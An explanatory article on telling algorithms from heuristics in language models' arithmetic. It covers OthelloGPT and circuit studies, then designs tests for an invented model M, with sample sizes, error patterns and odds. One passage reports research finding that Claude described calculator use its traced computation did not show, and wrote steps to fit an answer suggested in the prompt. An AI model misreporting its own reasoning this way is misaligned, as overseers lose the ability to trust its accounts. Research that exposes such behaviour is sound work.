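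These results support an assumption behind most behavioural tests, that a model tends to succeed on unfamiliar inputs when the mechanism it uses on familiar ones still works. However, some intermediate results strongly influenced the answer but barely predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computed them correctly even when its final answer was wrong. In those cases, the error may have come from a later step, and a tester who saw only the answer could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the method.

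### When a list of rules is an algorithm

A bag of heuristics that covered every case would be an algorithm, as the last-digit and size rules were for numbers below 100. OthelloGPT, the small transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, is a good test of how to distinguish the two. In Othello, a player places a piece so that it and another of their pieces trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces between them, and the trapped pieces change colour.

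*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that the network first computes what is on the board and then which moves are legal. It seems to compute the board using many rules, each about a small area of the board. One rule is that if someone plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error.

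The second step is tidier. There are 1,036 arrangements of pieces that can make a move legal. In three of the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that detected 75% of them almost perfectly, and 91% by a looser standard. Disabling such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 points on average, so individual neurons usually had little effect.

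The verdict differs between these two steps. A complete list of the 1,036 arrangements spells out the rules of Othello square by square, so a network that checked all of them at once would be using a correct algorithm for that board. The rules for working out the board are heuristics in the ordinary sense, because each is only usually right. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

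A reader's comment on the post suggests using an idea from the theory of circuits to distinguish an algorithm from a bag of heuristics. A circuit that adds two numbers in a few parallel steps also looks like a mass of unrelated local checks, but it is an algorithm because a short recipe generates the right circuit for numbers of any length. By this standard, a list of Othello rules is an algorithm if a short description produces the whole list, and a bag of heuristics if every rule has to be listed separately.

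This standard is useful to a person describing the network, but it has less bearing on how the network itself works. The 1,036 arrangements follow from one sentence about trapped lines, but OthelloGPT seems to have learned them for particular squares, and nothing in those neurons would help it on a board with ten rows. A person could use the short description to extend the method, as Levesque's extra page did for longer sums.

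A set of heuristic rules may have been the best method available to OthelloGPT. Replaying a game move by move can take up to 60 steps, and the network has eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. Its most probable move is illegal in about 1 in 10,000 positions. These errors are evidence of heuristics if they cluster in rare board arrangements that the rules handle badly, but if they are scattered, they could equally be occasional errors in a sound parallel procedure.

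### What looking inside leaves open

People choose the categories, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for rules that made sense to them and that models may use concepts that do not. Other researchers have described GPT-J, one of the four models Nikankin and colleagues studied, differently. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, these researchers found that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers as points on helices. A helix can record size along its length and remainders around its turns, so neurons that respond to ranges and remainders might be picking up different aspects of one shape. If so, "bag of heuristics" describes the parts correctly but not how they fit together. Nikankin and colleagues, discussing similar findings, instead regard such wave-like patterns as one ingredient among many.

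Circuits also give only a partial account of how a model works. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations cover a small part of what the model does. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attends to one token and not another. Nikankin and colleagues searched for circuits using only problems that the models got right. In both cases, the published mechanism comes from the examples where a mechanism was easiest to find.

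A model can use both reasoning and recall to answer a single prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and when they replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the answer became Sacramento. They also found a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin.

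Writing out a chain of thought can also change how a model computes an answer. A model that answers 36 + 59 directly by combining the sum's approximate size with its last digit might add 6 and 9, write down the carry and then add the tens if it wrote out its working. Together, these steps could carry out the school algorithm even if each came from heuristics inside the model, but only if the model uses what it writes. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news report on Anthropic's study, Claude described using a calculator on one harder problem when the traced computation showed a guess. When the prompt suggested an answer, Claude worked backwards from it and wrote steps to fit.

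The studies of Llama and OthelloGPT examined a single pass through the model's layers, as did Anthropic's tracing of 36 + 59. To learn how a model reached an answer after writing thousands of tokens, researchers would have to find out which of those tokens affected the answer and what happened inside the model at each one.

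## Planning and reading a full set of tests

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model, M, adds whole numbers by a general procedure. M and all its results are invented. The tester makes most decisions before seeing any scores, because almost any score is easy to explain afterwards.

### Deciding what to test

M with a Python interpreter and M alone are different systems. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version's few errors came from not using the code or miscopying its output. A test that lets M run code would therefore show little about how M itself adds.

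A chain of thought would also change what the test measures, because M could do the sum in base 10 and convert the result, as some models did in base 7. A correct answer would then not show that M can carry at nine. The tester therefore asks for the answer alone, and the verdict will apply only to M when it answers without a chain of thought.

A tester who lets the model show its working needs a rule for scoring unfinished answers. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave versions of a 7-billion-parameter model up to 2,048 tokens per sum. The most fully trained version often failed to finish six-digit sums. Dalton was studying completed reasoning, so he compared accuracy only on problems that the model finished. In a test of problem length, that choice would remove the problems that are hardest for the model. It is safer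 to count unfinished answers as wrong and report how many there were.

### Listing the rival routes

In *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2023) advises testers to work out which shortcuts could produce right answers, then add control conditions that expose them. One of Ivanova's examples is the Winograd Schema Challenge (Levesque et al., 2012), in which a system must work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small". By 2020, language models were right more than 90% of the time. But they still did better than chance when researchers deleted the first half of each sentence, which should have made the question unanswerable. The models must have got some of their answers from associations between words.

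For addition, *Learning to Execute* (2014) suggested two shortcuts: adding each column while ignoring carries, and splitting long numbers into pairs of digits whose sums the system has memorised. It helps to write each rival as a small program. *MalruleLib* (2026) does this for pupils' mistakes in mathematics, such as forgetting to add the carried number. M's tester can then run every program on every problem and see what each route predicts:

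| How M might add | 358 + 467 in base 9 | Random sums as they get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Carries, with occasional slips | 836, or 826 or 736 if it misses a carry | Gradual decline |
| Uses rules tied to familiar base-10 sums | 825 | Sharp drop beyond familiar lengths |
| Looks only three columns ahead for carries | 836, with similar slips | Gradual decline |
| Adds each column and ignores carries | 726 | Almost always wrong |

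The programs also show which problems produce the same answer for different errors. The problems in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* included one-digit sums in base 7, where 6 + 5 is 14. A model that answers 11 may have added in base 10, or it may have found the right value and written it in base 10. Longer sums separate these two errors. For 358 + 467 in base 9, adding in base 10 gives 825, while writing the right value in base 10 gives 681.

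The first and third rows of the table agree almost everywhere, so random sums will not distinguish carrying from looking three columns ahead. The tester plans an extra test to tell the two methods apart.

No list of rival explanations is ever complete. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) revives an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined an operation called "quus". It gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers don't show whether they mean "plus" or "quus". Nobody expects a model to have learned quus, but the three-column adder is a similar and realistic possibility.

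### Choosing the tests in advance

The tester's default task is adding two nine-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such pairs, far too many to memorise. The other tests use base 9, word problems, and sums of 18-digit and 36-digit numbers. All three lengths are multiples of three because Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5, which receives digits in groups of three, was noticeably more accurate at such lengths. A tester who went from nine digits to ten could mistake this effect for a limit on the length of numbers the model can add.

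The base-9 test has two controls. The first is a comprehension check, which M passes. The second matches the base-9 and base-10 problems for the number of carries, so that carries don't make either set harder.

The tester also writes down the prompt, the scoring rules and the main comparison, which is base 9 against base 10. This matters because trying another prompt takes almost no effort, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out. If a tester tries ten prompts and each independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming one or a few main comparisons beforehand and correcting for multiple tests if there are several.

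Some experimenting with the prompt is still necessary, since a confusing one could hide an ability that M has. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends adjusting the prompt on separate problems and never looking at the final ones while doing so. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider and the settings, because the same model can have different abilities when served by different providers.

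### How many problems?

A trial run suggests that M gets about 90% of the default sums right. The tester wants to be able to detect a fall to 80%, but could report a fall when there is none or miss a real one. By convention, testers often accept a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second. The chance of detecting a real fall, here 80%, is the test's *power*.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions. For one attempt at each problem and a different set of problems in each condition, it becomes

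*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *n* is the number of problems per condition, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square bracket measures how much luck affects the two scores. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so

*n* = 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 196

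The tester rounds this up to 200. Smaller falls need many more problems, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A fall from 90% to 85% would take about 680 problems per condition, while a fall to 70% would take only about 60. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples, so the figure of 60 is rough.

Using the same sums in both conditions can reduce the number of sums needed, because the tester can compare M's two answers to each one. If the same sums tend to be hard in both conditions, much of the chance variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, about 100 sums would be enough. If M's errors are random slips, the results are uncorrelated and reusing the sums doesn't reduce the number needed.

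### Why fifty rewrites are not fifty problems

It would be quicker to write four sums and have a program reword each one 50 times. That also makes 200 questions, but versions of the same sum tend to be easy or hard together, as in *GSM-Symbolic*. The standard correction divides the number of questions by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of versions of each problem and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same problem. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the 200 questions count as about eight independent ones. Writing more versions hardly helps, because the versions of one problem can never count as more than 1/ρ independent questions, which is two here. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example in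 which 25 versions with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4.

Miller measured the loss on a real test, MGSM, which asks 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, making 2,500 questions. Accounting for the repeated problems nearly doubled the uncertainty in the score, from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

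*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Fifty rewrites of four sums measure accuracy on those four sums very well, but M's tester wants to know its accuracy on the wider range. A tester who already has many rewrites of a few problems can use a mixed-effects model, or repeatedly resample whole problems with all their versions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. M's tester avoids the problem by using 200 different sums and rewording each one once.

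### Reading the scores

These are the invented results, with 200 problems in each row:

| Test | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits, base 10 | 180 | 90% |
| Nine digits, base 9 | 160 | 80% |
| The same base-10 sums as word problems | 178 | 89% |
| 18 digits, base 10 | 164 | 82% |
| 36 digits, base 10 | 130 | 65% |

The first row rules out the route that ignores carries, which would get fewer than 1% of random nine-digit sums right. The row doesn't distinguish between the other three routes.

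In base 9, accuracy fell by 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 17. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If M carries in both bases, its error rate per column would have to be about 2.4% in base 9 and 1.2% in base 10. That difference seems plausible for a less familiar base, so the score alone isn't strong evidence against carrying.

M's accuracy was one point lower on the word problems, but that doesn't prove that wording has no effect. M got 20 sums right only as symbols and 18 right only as word problems, which gives an interval for the change in accuracy from a 7-point loss to a 5-point gain. The tester had decided beforehand to treat any change of less than 10 points as small, and the whole interval is within that limit, so the result passes. M got only two sums wrong in both forms, about as many as we would expect if its errors in the two forms were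 unrelated, so the errors don't seem to be tied to particular sums.

To interpret M's scores on the longer sums, we can compare them with the scores expected if every column carried the same small risk of error. In that case, 90% accuracy at nine digits implies 81% at 18 digits and 66% at 36. M scored 82% and 65%, so these results show no sign that its method breaks down on long numbers.

### Reading the wrong answers

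M gave 40 wrong answers in base 9. Here are two ways that they might have divided up:

| Wrong answer | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the base-10 answer | 31 | 2 |
| One carry missed or added | 5 | 29 |
| Right value, written in base 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Anything else | 3 | 8 |

Both patterns give a score of 80%, but they mean different things. In pattern A, M often worked in base 10 from start to finish. It got 95% of the other 169 problems right, so it had a good method for base 9 but did not always use it. The tester should find out why, perhaps by repeating the instruction next to each sum. If the base-10 answers disappeared, the fault would lie in how M handles the instruction, not in how it adds.

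Suppose that M's errors followed pattern B, in which M almost always worked in base 9 but made mistakes with single carries, scattered across the columns. Rules tied to familiar base-10 sums would not produce this pattern.

Errors in real models also fall into recognisable types. Bie and colleagues used fixed rules to look for two types. In misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. They counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits matched a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. In a close-carry mistake, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry. Together these types covered 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

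For several models, the close-carry errors looked mostly like independent slips. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models use error-prone strategies and have not found a reliable way to add. Both can be true, because a sound procedure with frequent slips is also unreliable.

Errors of the same type can have different causes. When the three-column adder misses a carry from farther away, the column next to the wrong digit adds up to 10 once the missing carry is included. Under Bie and colleagues' rules, this counts as a close-carry error, the same as a random slip. To tell the two causes apart, the tester has to check how far the carry had travelled.

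Right answers can also mislead, because the written steps that accompany them may be wrong. Barman and colleagues gave models a step-by-step rule for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of steps. Testers should score the steps as well as the answer when a test allows written working.

### Combining the tests

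Three results seem to favour carrying: the errors in base 9, the steady score on word problems and the gradual decline with length. Calculating the odds from each result and multiplying them could be misleading.

Suppose that, after the default test, the tester assigns a probability of 50% to carrying, 40% to rules tied to familiar sums and 10% to the three-column adder. Carrying had a 0.8 chance of producing each of the three results, as did the three-column adder. The rules tied to familiar sums had a 0.1 chance of producing the result in base 9, a 0.4 chance for word problems and a 0.1 chance for longer sums.

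For someone who lumps the two rivals together, the chance of the base-9 result without carrying is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, because the familiar rules make up four fifths of the rivals' probability. The result is 0.8 ÷ 0.24, or 3.3, times as likely with carrying. The same calculation gives 1.7 for word problems and 3.3 for longer sums. The table compares the product of these ratios with the odds from updating each route separately:

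| Odds in favour of carrying, after | Multiplying the ratios | Updating each route |
|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | 3.3 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Word problems | 5.6 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Longer sums | 18.5 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |

The right-hand column is correct. The base-9 result nearly eliminates the familiar rules, so the three-column adder accounts for two thirds of the remaining doubt. That adder handles word problems and longer random sums as well as carrying does, so more tests of this kind can't make it less likely relative to carrying. However many the tester runs, the odds in favor of carrying will never exceed 5 to 1, the starting ratio of carrying to the adder.

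The tests share a weakness. Random sums rarely contain long carries, so the three-column adder fails on only about 0.3% of random nine-digit sums. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 study of panels of AI judges, describes a similar problem, in which the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Ivanova recommends tests that vary in content and format, but variety helps only if the tests would catch different rival heuristics.

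The extra test checks the remaining rival explanation, that the system looks only three columns ahead and otherwise assumes no carry. All 200 sums contain six neighbouring columns that each add up to nine. In half of them, a carry arrives from the right and has to pass through all six columns, while in the other half no carry arrives. A system that carries properly should do about equally well on both halves, but one that looks only three columns ahead should fail the first half.

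M gets 91 of 100 right when no carry arrives and 4 of 100 right when one does. Occasional slips can't explain such a difference. Suppose the tester puts the chance of this result at 0.8 for the three-column adder, 0.3 for the familiar rules and 0.01 for carrying. The last figure isn't zero because the test itself could contain a mistake. The odds then change from 4.8 to 1 in favour of carrying to about 16 to 1 against it.

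The tester concludes that M, when answering directly, adds column by column and can change the point at which it carries, but misses carries that come from too far away, so its procedure is not general. Testing shorter runs of nines would show how far away a carry can start before M misses it. If the limit is three columns, accuracy should fall sharply between runs of two and runs of three.
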